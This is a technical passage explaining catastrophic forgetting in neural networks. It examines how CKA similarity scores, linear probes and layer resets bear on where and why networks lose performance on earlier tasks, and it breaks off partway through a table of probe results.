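# Before-and-after similarity scores as evidence about catastrophic forgetting, and methods that follow representations through training

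## Catastrophic forgetting and what an explanation of it must show

Catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference, is a large drop in a neural network's performance on an earlier task when it trains on a later one. It is the main obstacle in continual learning, the part of machine learning that deals with data arriving in sequence instead of all at once.

The usual small example of catastrophic forgetting uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) divided the classes into two tasks of five. The network trains on the first task until it can classify those images, then trains on the second without any images from the first. In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) ran this procedure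 on a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, and accuracy on the first task dropped from 85% to about 64%. Random guessing among five classes would score 20%, so the network lost roughly a third of its accuracy above chance.

A network stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit acts on another, and both tasks use largely the same weights. Training on the second task adjusts them to reduce errors on that task, and nothing in the procedure penalises damage to the first. This is the cause of forgetting in broad terms, but it is harder to find out which adjustments do the damage and what kind of damage it is.

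Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen first described catastrophic forgetting in 1989. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, a review by French (1999), describes their best-known experiment, in which a small network learned the 17 addition facts that involve a one (1+1 through 9+1, and 1+2 through 1+9) and then trained on the 17 that involve a two. Within one to five learning trials on the twos, correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. They fell to 1% five trials later and to zero by 15 trials. Researchers had expected only mild interference. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had guessed in 1986 that the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks. McCloskey and Cohen chose the word "catastrophic" because the loss was so much worse than anything seen in people, according to van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning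 and Catastrophic Forgetting*. The same chapter rules out a shortage of capacity as the cause, because the same network learns both tasks when training mixes them together.

Some later rounds of training do less harm than this. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) examined almost 30 pairings of a language model with a widely used form of further training. They found mostly low to moderate forgetting, less than the continual-learning literature had suggested. The worst losses tended to be on questions about culture and general knowledge.

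### The three learning scenarios

How badly a network forgets depends a good deal on its output layer, the final units, which turn internal activity into an answer. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three scenarios and illustrates them on Split MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits split into five tasks of two digits each.

In task-incremental learning, the task's identity is always available to the network, and each task can have its own output units, called a head. Split MNIST then needs five heads of two units each. The CIFAR-10 example above is task-incremental, with two heads on a shared body.

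In domain-incremental learning, every task uses the same output units. Split MNIST needs only two units in this setting, and the digits 0 and 2 can count as the same class (even digits) although they come from different tasks.

In class-incremental learning, each digit has its own output unit, and all ten units compete in a single layer. The network must therefore tell apart classes that never appeared together in training. For example, a network that learns cats and dogs first and cows and horses later has to distinguish a cat from a cow only in the class-incremental scenario.

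Sequential training with no countermeasure left the network with an average accuracy over all five tasks of 84% in the task-incremental case, 60% in the domain-incremental case and 20% in the class-incremental case. Training on everything at once gave 98% or better in all three. Guessing would yield 50%, 50% and 10%, so the domain-incremental network ended only 10 points above chance. In the class-incremental case, a network that got the last two digits right and the other eight wrong would also score 20%. Gigante, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks*, explain the class-incremental result by noting that the best policy during training on any one task is never to predict another task's classes.

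The scenarios also differ in which explanations of forgetting are possible. With separate heads, the old task's output units receive no training signal while the network trains on the new task, so if their answers go wrong, the activity reaching them must have changed. With a shared output layer, training can also change the final weights directly, so the old answers can fail even if nothing below that layer has changed. Ramasesh and colleagues found that forgetting still occurs in a simplified network of this kind, in which everything below the last layer is frozen after the first task.

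### Representations, readouts and probes

The networks discussed here consist of layers of units. For a given input, each unit computes one number, its activation, from the activations of earlier layers. Running *n* images through the network and recording the activations of one layer's *p* units gives a matrix with one row per image and one column per unit. This *n* × *p* matrix is the layer's representation of those images. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) uses the same matrix but subtracts each column's mean, so that a constant offset in a unit's activation has no effect.

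A checkpoint, or snapshot, is a copy of the network's weights saved at one moment of training. Running the same images through two checkpoints gives two matrices, which we can compare because each row corresponds to the same image in both.

The readout is the later computation that turns a representation into an answer. For the last hidden layer, the readout is the head. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, write the network as *f*(*x*) = *h*(φ(*x*)), where φ maps an input *x* to the last hidden layer's activations and the head *h*(*z*) = *Wz* + *b* maps those activations to one score per class. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. For a middle layer, the readout is all the layers above it.

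Since the readout can fail while the representation remains usable, researchers need a way to test the representation alone. The standard tool is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced for this kind of diagnosis in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. Researchers freeze the network, collect a layer's activations, and fit a new linear classifier to predict the correct labels from them. Fitting the probe doesn't alter the network, and Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. The fitting problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

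A linear probe finds only what a linear classifier can use, so a low probe score does not prove that the information has gone. Alain and Bengio give the example of a photograph of a lion printed as raw hexadecimal code, which contains all the information but which nobody could quickly recognize as a lion. Probes can also do well on untrained layers, so a high score does not prove that the network ever learned anything. In a small digit classifier with random weights, Alain and Bengio saw probe error fall from 8% on the raw input to 2% on the random features. The change in probe accuracy between two checkpoints is therefore better evidence of forgetting than the accuracy at either one. Davari and colleagues call a fall in probe accuracy on an old task after later training "representation forgetting".

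### Three questions about an old task

These tools can separate three questions that the word "forgetting" tends to combine. The first is whether the network still answers old-task questions correctly. Observed accuracy, meaning accuracy on the old task with the network's current readout, measures this. The second is whether the answer can still be read from the network's activations, which probe accuracy addresses within the limits just described. The third is whether the activations have changed. This change is called drift, whether or not it does any harm, and a similarity score between the two checkpoints measures it.

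The two-task CIFAR-10 experiment gives a different answer to each. The probe and similarity figures below are for the last block of the ResNet.

| Question | Measurement | After task 1 | After task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the network still answer? | Observed accuracy | about 85% | 63.6% |
| Can the answer still be read? | Linear-probe accuracy | 85.8% | 80.1% |
| Have the activations changed? | Similarity of the two checkpoints (CKA, from 0 to 1) | – | 0.22 |

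The accuracy figures come from Davari and colleagues, who copied the models and training procedure of Ramasesh and colleagues and took the similarity score from them. The rows therefore describe one training recipe, not one trained network. Even so, the network's own accuracy on the first task fell by about 21 points, while that of a newly fitted classifier fell by fewer than six. Most of the information the first task needs could still be read out linearly, but the old head no longer used it well. Someone who saw only the similarity score of 0.22 would probably have guessed that much more of that information was lost. Fitting the new classifier requires labelled data from the old task, so it measures what remains but doesn't fix the forgetting.

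Suppose the last layer beneath the old task's head has one unit active for cats and another for ships, and training on a new task swaps their roles. The old head now classifies every cat as a ship and every ship as a cat, so accuracy on those two classes falls to zero. The activations still carry the same information, and a probe trained on them would score as well as before. Davari and colleagues use a general version of this example, one that reshuffles all the units beneath the heads, to argue that standard accuracy cannot distinguish a trivial rearrangement from a real loss of information.

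Lanzillotta and colleagues call a fall in observed accuracy shallow forgetting and a fall in probe accuracy deep forgetting. In their image-classification experiments, the gap was wide when tasks shared a head and considerably smaller when each task had its own. The distinction is older than these terms. According to French, Phil Hetherington and Mark Seidenberg applied a "savings" measure to networks in 1989, counting how long a network took to relearn the old material. Networks that had apparently forgotten everything often relearned it very quickly, though later work found cases in which they did not.

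A before-and-after comparison scores the similarity between a layer's representations before and after training on the new task. It measures only drift. Drift can be harmless if the readout changes along with the activations or is insensitive to the change. And with a shared head, as noted above, a network can fail on the old task without any drift. A low score is therefore a reason to look more closely at a layer, but it does not by itself show why the network forgot.

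### What an explanation has to supply

An explanation of a particular case of forgetting should pass four tests. It should establish:

- what the network lost or misread;
- where in the network this happened;
- when during training it happened;
- whether undoing the change restores performance.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to what a model has forgotten, because it lets a gain on one fact offset the loss of another. Harmon and colleagues instead count the questions a model answered correctly before further training and wrongly after it. Some of these changes can come from chance, since two classifiers that guess at random on yes-or-no questions will show this pattern on a quarter of the items. Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of this effect, and add that a wrong answer may only mean that the model failed to retrieve knowledge it still has. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in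 *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, argue that many performance drops are of this type. Inside the network, the corresponding distinction is between how readable a feature is and how well later layers read it, where a feature is a pattern that a layer encodes as a direction in its activations. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, treat this distinction as essential. If a feature remains fully readable, realigning the readout can recover the lost performance.

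The layer that changed most is not necessarily the one whose change caused the harm. Comparing two checkpoints also can't show when between them a loss occurred. Gigante and colleagues argue that watching a network's states evolve gives more insight than inspecting it at a single point.

The most demanding test is to undo the change, because this is an intervention and not just a correlation. After training a network on the second task, Ramasesh and colleagues reset blocks of layers to their earlier weights. Resetting the layers nearest the output raised first-task accuracy significantly, and far more than resetting the layers nearest the input. This is evidence of where the harmful changes occurred, but weaker evidence of what they were, since a reset reverses every change in a layer, harmful or not.

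One recent account passes all four tests. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on invented biographies. Facts about the people in set A, such as their home towns and employers, used one half of the possible answers, and facts about those in set B used the other half. The researchers then trained the model further, only on new people whose answers came from B's half. Recall of the A facts collapsed, partly recovered even though no A fact reappeared, and then slowly declined.

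On Palit and colleagues' account, early training pushed the internal states of all the A facts in a common direction, towards the new answers. This hid the A facts but left the differences between them nearly intact. Separate changes to individual facts built up more slowly and did the lasting damage. The shift appears at the input to the final readout and comes mostly from the weights that write content into the network's running state. The collapse came well before the network had learned the new facts, and the shift shrank as it learned them. When Palit and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size, the number of training steps to the low point varied by a factor of three, but accuracy on the new facts at that point stayed nearly the same. Subtracting the common part of the change from the network's output scores removed the collapse and left only the slow erosion.

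They then removed the single strongest direction from each weight update in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model. Recall of old facts largely returned, whereas removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. When the new facts were about real products, recall of the old facts declined and never recovered during training, which looks like permanent loss, but the same edit still restored most of them. These results come from one model, and the two kinds of new facts they tried on it differ in several ways at once.

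## How a similarity score is computed and what it leaves open

The similarity score of 0.22 in the two-task CIFAR-10 experiment is linear centered kernel alignment, or CKA. Statisticians have used the same quantity since the 1970s under the name RV coefficient. Kornblith and colleagues proposed it in 2019 for comparing neural networks, and researchers who study forgetting soon adopted it. The calculation uses only two matrices of activations, without any labels, accuracies or readouts, which is the main reason one score can fit several explanations of forgetting.

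### From activations to a score

Let *X* and *Y* be one layer's representations of the same *n* inputs at two checkpoints, with each column's mean subtracted. CKA measures how similar the inputs are to one another within each representation, then compares the two patterns of similarity, rather than comparing the matrices entry by entry. The calculation has three steps.

1. Multiply *X* by its own transpose. The result, *XX*ᵀ, has one row and one column per input, and its entry for inputs *i* and *j* is the dot product of their activations. The entry is large and positive if the layer responds to both inputs in the same way, and negative if it responds in opposite ways relative to its average. Do the same for *Y*.
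2. Multiply each entry of *XX*ᵀ by the matching entry of *YY*ᵀ and add up the products. The sum is the trace of *XX*ᵀ*YY*ᵀ. Moving the last factor of a product to the front leaves the trace unchanged, so the sum also equals ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖², where ‖*A*‖ stands for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of *A*'s squared entries.
3. Divide by the norms of the two similarity matrices. These are ‖*XX*ᵀ‖ and ‖*YY*ᵀ‖, which equal ‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ and ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖.

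The result is

CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖).

This is the cosine of the angle between the two similarity matrices when each is written out as one long list of numbers. The numerator is a sum of squares, so the score can't be negative. It reaches 1 only when one similarity matrix is a positive multiple of the other. Other versions of CKA replace the dot product with a different measure of how alike two inputs are, but Kornblith and colleagues got similar results with a Gaussian version in most of their experiments.

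Davari and colleagues print a different formula, which squares the two norms in the denominator. With that formula, two identical matrices would score 1/‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖² instead of 1, and doubling every activation would change the score. The extra squares are almost certainly a misprint, because they describe the score as unaffected by scaling.

### Which changes affect the score

Rotating or reflecting a representation has no effect on CKA. If *Q* is a rotation or reflection, then *QQ*ᵀ is the identity matrix, so the similarity matrix of *XQ* is *XQQ*ᵀ*X*ᵀ = *XX*ᵀ. Permuting the units is a special case. Multiplying every activation by the same positive number also has no effect, because the factor cancels in the division. Neither does adding a constant to all of a unit's activations, because subtracting the column means removes it.

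Other invertible linear maps, such as stretching one unit and not the others, generally do change the score, even though they destroy no information. Researchers disagree about whether a similarity score should respond to such maps. Maithra Raghu and colleagues argued in 2017 that it should not, because the next layer can undo any invertible linear map by adjusting its weights. Kornblith and colleagues disagreed for two reasons. First, if a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, a score that no invertible linear map can change can't distinguish between full-rank representations. Second, training is sensitive to scale. Gradient descent learns first along the directions in which activations vary most, and networks trained from different random starts tend to develop similar high-variance directions.

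"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" reports a test on ten convolutional networks of the same design, trained from different random starts. For each layer of one network, the test found the most similar layer in another and checked whether it was at the same depth. Linear CKA matched the layers correctly 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for a score based on linear regression and 15.1% for the best score based on canonical correlations. On transformers the gap largely disappeared, and all the measures did reasonably well. The test is good evidence that CKA captures something stable about layers. But it compares separately trained networks that all do the same job, so it can't show whether a low score means that a network has lost an ability.

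When two networks start from different random weights, the numbering of their units is arbitrary, so it makes sense for a similarity score to disregard it. But successive checkpoints of one network share a numbering, and the old head depends on it. In their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) advise choosing a measure that is invariant to exactly those transformations under which the representations count as equivalent. For a fixed old head, a representation with its units reordered is not equivalent to the original.

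### Four inputs and four changes

A layer with two units and four inputs is enough to show how far CKA and accuracy can come apart. Let

*u* = (1, 1, −1, −1) and *v* = (1, −1, 1, −1).

Both lists have a mean of zero, and their dot product is zero. At the first checkpoint, unit 1 has activations 3*u* and unit 2 has activations *v*, so *X* = [3*u*, *v*] and the four inputs map to (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The old task is to report the sign of unit 2, which the old readout does correctly for all four inputs.

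Suppose later training changes the activations in one of four ways. For each, the table gives the CKA between the original and changed representations, the accuracy of the old readout, and the accuracy of a linear probe fitted to the new activations of the same four inputs.

| Change | New activations | CKA | Old-readout accuracy | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units swapped | [*v*, 3*u*] | 1.00 | 50% | 100% |
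| Units rescaled | [*u*, 3*v*] | 0.22 | 100% | 100% |
| Weak unit deleted | [3*u*, 0] | 0.994 | 50% | 50% |
| Strong unit deleted | [0, *v*] | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

In the rescaled case, the first row of *XX*ᵀ before the change is (10, 8, −8, −10). Input 1 resembles input 2 because both strongly activate unit 1. After the change, the row is (10, −8, 8, −10), and input 1 resembles input 3. Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives 100 − 64 − 64 + 100 = 72. The squared entries of either row add up to 328, so the ratio is 72/328, or about 0.22. The other three rows give the same ratio.

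The short form of the formula is quicker for the deletions. *X*ᵀ*X* has 36 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √(36² + 4²), or about 36.2. Deleting the weak unit gives a CKA of 36²/(36.2 × 36) = 0.994, and deleting the strong unit gives 4²/(36.2 × 4) = 0.11. Swapping the units only changes their order, so CKA stays at 1.

The two changes that ruin the old readout score at or near 1, while the two harmless changes score near 0. Rescaling even helps the old task, because unit 2 now separates the two classes by three times the distance. CKA doesn't distinguish helpful changes from harmful ones, so a change that strengthens an old feature can lower the score as much as one that damages the feature. Davari and colleagues raise this as a limitation of using CKA to measure forgetting.

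The two damaging changes also need different remedies. After the swap, a new readout would restore perfect accuracy. After the deletion of the weak unit, inputs 1 and 2 have identical activations but opposite labels, and so do inputs 3 and 4, so no classifier reading these activations could get more than half of the inputs right. The layer has lost all information about the labels, even though its CKA of 0.994 would suggest that it was stable.

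This happens because CKA gives more weight to directions with more variance. Kornblith and colleagues rewrite the formula as a sum over pairs of principal directions, one from each representation, with each pair weighted by the product of the variances along them. In the example, unit 1 has nine times the variance of unit 2, so when neither unit changes, unit 1 contributes 81 times as much to the numerator. Unit 2, which the old task depends on, contributes 16 of the 1,312 parts, or about 1.2%.

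This example was built so that the old label depends on the weak unit. If the label were instead the sign of unit 1, the strong unit, all four CKA scores would be the same, but deleting the weak unit would do no harm and deleting the strong one would destroy the information needed to recover the label. CKA would then rank the two deletions correctly. CKA measures how much of the overall arrangement has survived, and how well this tracks forgetting depends on whether the task relies on the directions that dominate the arrangement.

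### Other families of scores

Would a different measure do better? Klabunde and colleagues catalogue dozens of them, in several families. Three are common alternatives to CKA.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of the units in *X* and the weighted sum of the units in *Y* that correlate most strongly. It then finds more such pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until there are no units left to pair. The score is the average of the correlations, or of their squares. Applying an invertible linear map to *X* or *Y* doesn't change it. Two popular variants, SVCCA and PWCCA, give less weight to minor directions and in general lose this property. SVCCA drops low-variance directions before applying CCA, and PWCCA weights each correlation by its importance to the original activations.

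Orthogonal Procrustes rotates or reflects one representation to bring it as close as possible to the other, then measures the distance that remains. This distance is zero for a perfect match and has no fixed upper limit. Unlike CKA, the basic version of this distance changes if all the activations are multiplied by the same factor.

For each input, a nearest-neighbour score takes the *k* other inputs with the most similar activations in each representation and measures how much the two lists overlap. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that such scores compare which inputs are neighbours, not how far apart they are. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes them as capturing local consistency, and CKA as capturing global alignment.

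Applying all of these measures to the four-input example gives the following scores. The CCA score is the mean of the squared correlations, counting a deleted unit as zero. The neighbour score uses one neighbour per input.

| Measure | Units swapped | Units rescaled | Weak unit deleted | Strong unit deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.994 | 0.11 |
| CCA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
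| Procrustes distance (0 = identical) | 0 | 5.7 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Neighbour overlap | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *Old-readout accuracy* | *50%* | *100%* | *50%* | *100%* |

CCA handles the rescaling well but gives the two deletions the same score, though only one of them matters to the old task. The Procrustes distance ranks the four changes in the same order as CKA. Neighbour overlap is perfect for both damaging changes and zero for both harmless ones. The plain distance between *X* and *Y*, measured without first rotating one onto the other, would at least register the swap (8.9), but it would be smallest for deleting the weak unit. None of these scores uses the label, so none can take into account whether the old task needs a deleted unit.

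In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) offer a general account of why similarity measures disagree. They score two representations by how well each can reconstruct the other using only a certain family of maps, such as rotations or all linear maps. Enlarging the family can raise the score but not lower it, so two representations may look different under rotations and identical under linear maps. Among fully connected image classifiers, linear CKA closely tracked the reconstruction score for rotations plus uniform scaling, with an *R*² of 0.937, compared with 0.650 for SVCCA. Linear CKA therefore roughly measures how well a rotation and uniform scaling could turn one representation into the other.

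They also tested whether similar representations support similar performance. They trained a small connecting layer from one network's representation to another's, attached the second network's remaining layers, and measured how much of the second network's accuracy the combined network kept. As the reconstruction score approached 1, the combined network became nearly certain to keep more than 95% of that accuracy, but many pairs with low scores also kept that much. High similarity was therefore sufficient but not necessary for similar performance.

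That result is consistent with the swapped units, which have a CKA of 1 but an accuracy of 50% with the old readout, because Almudévar and Ortega allow a newly trained connecting layer, which could swap the units back. Their guarantee applies to what a refitted readout could recover, not to the old readout. It is also exact only for perfect similarity, so it is not exact at a CKA of 0.994.

### CKA as an average over tasks

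Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) derive a precise connection between CKA and linear readouts in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*. They take a list of target answers *z*, one number per input, and fit a linear readout to each representation. Each readout maximizes the overlap between its outputs and *z*, minus a penalty on the size of its weights. With the penalty that corresponds to CKA, the best readout's outputs are proportional to *XX*ᵀ*z* for one representation and *YY*ᵀ*z* for the other. The dot product of the two lists of outputs measures how well the readouts agree for that *z*.

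Harvey and colleagues show that averaging the agreement over random targets that are uncorrelated across inputs and have equal variance, then normalizing, gives exactly linear CKA. Changing the penalty on the readout gives the mean squared CCA score instead. Both scores therefore describe how well two representations agree on average over all possible ways of labelling the inputs, including many that no one would use, whereas forgetting concerns one labelling.

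In the four-input example, setting *z* = *v* picks out the old task from this average. At the first checkpoint, the fitted readout's outputs are proportional to 4*v*. After the weak unit disappears, they are zero on every input, so agreement on the old task is zero even though the average over tasks is 0.994. After each of the other three changes, the outputs are still a positive multiple of *v*. These results match the column of probe accuracies. Harvey and colleagues suggest that measuring agreement on one chosen task may be useful when a researcher has a specific hypothesis, although this gives up CKA's main convenience of not needing labels.

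Even then, the method fits a new readout to each representation, so it would not detect that the old readout fails after the swap. Procrustes distance is also linked to refitted readouts. Harvey and colleagues prove that if the distance between two representations is small, their best readouts give similar outputs on average, but similar outputs imply a small distance only when the activations vary along few directions. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) stresses that such measures were never meant to establish that two networks work by the same mechanism.

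### Equivalent networks with different representations

There is a general result behind the four-input example. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) analysed networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, in which an input *x* produces hidden activations *W*₁*x* and output *W*₂*W*₁*x*. For any invertible matrix *Q*, replacing *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for every input, because *W*₂*Q*⁻¹*QW*₁ = *W*₂*W*₁, but the hidden activations become *QW*₁*x*.

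The rescaled units are an example of this, where *Q* divides unit 1 by three and multiplies unit 2 by three. Rescaling like this can bring CKA arbitrarily close to zero, while a matching change to the readout keeps every output the same. If the original activations are [*su*, *v*] and the new ones are [*u*, *sv*], CKA is 2*s*²/(*s*⁴ + 1), which is 0.22 when *s* is 3 and 0.02 when *s* is 10.

Because the equivalent solutions form a continuous set, a network can drift through them. Braun and colleagues simulated this drift by repeatedly adding a little noise to the weights and then returning the network to a perfect solution. They compared representations using representational similarity analysis, a relative of CKA that correlates the distances between inputs in two representations. When the weights were otherwise unconstrained, the scores fluctuated unpredictably, even between networks that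 computed the same function. A linear decoder fitted to the initial hidden layer quickly became inaccurate, but the network's output never changed because its own readout moved together with the hidden layer. Neither a low similarity score nor the failure of an old decoder is enough to show that the network has lost anything.

A hidden layer can vary in more ways than the formula with *Q* describes, because it can also carry information that the task doesn't need, as long as the readout cancels it. Braun and colleagues used this to make the matrix of hidden activations, displayed as an image, show an elephant in a network that solved a small classification task perfectly. In a nonlinear network trained on handwritten digits, they similarly altered the hidden activations for 1,024 images to form a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image.

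Networks with the same representation can also compute different functions. If training changes only *W*₂, as can happen with a shared head, CKA stays at 1 even if the outputs change completely.

Braun and colleagues also prove a limit on this freedom, which depends on the type of noise a network must withstand. When random noise disturbs the inputs, the expected error grows with ‖*W*₂*W*₁‖², which depends only on the product of the two weight matrices. Inserting *Q* and *Q*⁻¹ doesn't change the product, so robustness to input noise barely constrains the hidden layer. Good performance on new data doesn't constrain it either.

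With noise in the weights, by contrast, the expected error grows with ‖*W*₁*X*‖² + ‖*W*₂‖², after a convenient scaling of the noise, where *X* now holds one input per column. This sum depends on the separate sizes of the hidden activations and the readout weights, so an arbitrary *Q* will usually increase it. The solutions that minimize it all have the same similarity matrix, which the training data alone determine, and their hidden activations differ only by rotations and reflections. Braun and colleagues call such representations task-specific. CKA is unaffected by these transformations, so any two of these solutions for the same task would have a CKA of 1, and a lower score would be evidence that something had changed.

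The change could still be harmless. Suppose the network in the four-input example has to output *v*, and does so with a weight of 1 on unit 2 and 0 on unit 1. The sum that determines its sensitivity to weight noise is 40 + 1 = 41. Deleting unit 1, which is strong but unused, reduces the sum to 4 + 1 = 5. Training that favors robustness to weight noise would therefore tend to remove unit 1, and the network's CKA with the earlier checkpoint would fall to 0.11 while its output stayed correct.

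These proofs cover only two-layer linear networks, and they describe which solutions exist, not which ones training will find. The evidence for nonlinear networks is experimental. Braun and colleagues trained two-layer digit classifiers from eight random starts, then altered them without changing their outputs, for example by duplicating units or adding units with no outgoing weights. As in the linear theory, the altered networks were more sensitive than the originals to noise in their weights, but not to noise in their inputs. Gradient descent often favours solutions with small weights, so ordinary training may stay closer to the task-specific solutions than the full range of possible solutions would suggest.

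In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue that the choice of similarity measure matters little when the task is hard enough. They consider pairs of networks that solve a hard task using no more units than they need. They prove that if a linear map relates the two networks at two adjacent layers, the units in the earlier layer match one to one. That would rule out most of the freedom that Braun and colleagues describe.

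It would not justify using CKA, though. For networks built from ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative, the match in the theorem allows each unit its own scale. By that standard, [3*u*, *v*] and [*u*, 3*v*] match perfectly, yet their CKA is 0.22. The condition about spare units is also hard to meet in studies of forgetting, because a network that can learn both tasks when their data are mixed probably has more units than the first task requires.

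## The layer-by-layer evidence and its re-examination with linear probes

The best-known evidence that forgetting happens mainly near a network's output comes from Ramasesh and colleagues. They used CKA to compare layers before and after training on a second task, then froze and restored layers to see which changes mattered. Davari and colleagues later fitted linear probes to the same kinds of layers and found much less damage than the CKA scores suggested. Others have since argued that the probes understate the damage.

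### Freezing and resetting layers

Ramasesh and colleagues used two pairs of tasks. The first was split CIFAR-10, with airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer in one task and dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks in the other. Each task had its own head. The researchers repeated the experiment with three other class splits.

The second pair of tasks came from CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes in 20 broader groups. In both tasks the network classified images by group, but the classes in each group changed. For example, the aquatic mammals group contained dolphins in the first task and whales in the second, and the fruit and vegetables group contained apples and then oranges. Both tasks used the same head.

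They trained three types of image classifier. VGG is a plain stack of convolutional layers, while ResNet and DenseNet add connections that skip over layers. In all three, CKA between the two checkpoints was high near the input and much lower near the output. In the ResNet trained on split CIFAR-10, it fell from 0.97 in the first block to 0.22 in the last.

The freezing experiment kept the lowest layers fixed while the network trained on the second task. Freezing the first few layers had little effect on second-task accuracy, so the network could learn the second task about as well without changing them. This is only indirect evidence about the first task, because those layers might still change during ordinary training and harm first-task performance.

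The resets described earlier give more direct evidence than CKA, and they helped far more when they restored the highest layers than when they restored the lowest. CKA can only show that drift and forgetting occurred together, whereas a reset changes one part of the network and holds the rest constant, so we can measure how that part affects the accuracy we want to explain. Resetting the upper layers also tests the lower ones. If the old upper layers work well on top of the changed lower layers, then the lower layers must still produce activations that the old upper layers can use. A new probe can't establish this, because it is trained to use the changed activations.

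The small gain from restoring only the lowest layers is weaker evidence than the large gain from restoring the top layers. The restored lower layers feed into upper layers that have adapted to the retrained lower layers, and this mismatch could hide some of the benefit.

Ramasesh and colleagues also kept the lower stages at their weights from after the second task, restored the upper stages, and retrained the upper stages on the first task. Retraining only the last couple of stages nearly recovered the original accuracy and in some cases exceeded it, which suggests that training on the second task had sometimes improved the lower layers for the first.

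They also investigated the source of the drift. A new head starts with random weights, and training normally adjusts it together with the layers beneath it. When they first trained the new head alone for up to five epochs, the network forgot less of the old task and learned the new one about as well. Some of the harmful change in the upper layers therefore came from the head's untrained starting weights rather than from anything the new task required.

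### Two remedies and a counterexample

Ramasesh and colleagues then examined two common methods for reducing forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty to the new task's loss,

(λ/2) Σᵢ *F*ᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²,

where θᵢ\* is a weight's value after the old task, *F*ᵢ estimates how much the old task's predictions depend on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Replay stores some of the old training data and mixes it into later training. As either method became stronger, the network forgot less and CKA rose, especially in the upper layers. They concluded that both methods work by stabilizing those layers.

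This is weaker evidence than the resets, because strengthening either method changes drift and forgetting at the same time. With EWC, a higher CKA follows almost directly from the design, since the penalty discourages weights from moving. A network that stopped learning would have a CKA of 1 and no forgetting.

Their own counterexample shows that stable upper layers are not necessary. It uses the simplified network mentioned earlier, in which training on the second task changes only the final weights. The output is *f*(*x*) = Σ θ_μ *g*_μ(*x*), where the features *g*_μ are frozen and the weights θ_μ are trainable. One training step on new-task examples *x*′ with learning rate η changes the output for an old image *x* by

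Δ*f*(*x*) = −η Σ Θ(*x*, *x*′) ∂*L*/∂*f*(*x*′), where Θ(*x*, *x*′) = Σ *g*_μ(*x*) *g*_μ(*x*′).

The sum in the first formula runs over the new-task examples, and *L* is the loss. Θ measures how much the features of the two images overlap. If old and new images activate the features in orthogonal patterns, every Θ is zero, and the final weights can change by any amount without affecting the old predictions.

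To produce this situation, Ramasesh and colleagues rotated the features of the second-task images. The network learned to distinguish cars from planes, then cats from horses. Its final weights changed greatly with or without the rotation, but it forgot badly only when the features were not rotated. Someone judging by the change in the final weights would have expected forgetting in both cases. CKA would have suggested no forgetting in either, since the features of the old images never changed and would score 1 both times.

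In this model, forgetting depends on the overlap between two tasks at one checkpoint, not on the similarity of one task's activations at two checkpoints. But overlap alone is not enough to cause forgetting. If the second task is identical to the first, overlap is at its maximum, but more training on the same data does no harm. The model therefore suggests that tasks of intermediate similarity cause the most forgetting. An experiment tested this by blending second-task images and labels with those of the first task in different proportions, and forgetting was worst at intermediate blends.

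### Probes on the same layers

Davari and colleagues measured representation forgetting in each layer. Suppose a network has weights θ_*a* just after it learns task *a* and weights θ_*b* at some later point, and *W*_*a* and *W*_*b* are the probes for the two checkpoints, both fitted to the training data of task *a*. Representation forgetting is the difference in test accuracy:

Acc(*W*_*a* *f*_θ*a*) − Acc(*W*_*b* *f*_θ*b*).

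Because each checkpoint has its own probe, reordering the units beneath the old head doesn't affect this number.

They repeated the split CIFAR-10 experiment and listed their probe results next to the CKA scores of Ramasesh and colleagues. The probe columns give accuracy on the first task.

| Network | Block | CKA | Probe after task 1 | Probe after task 2 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
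| ResNet | 0 | 0.97 | 63.54% | 64.62% | +1.08 |
| ResNet | 1 | 0.93 | 68.24% | 69.50% | +1.26 |
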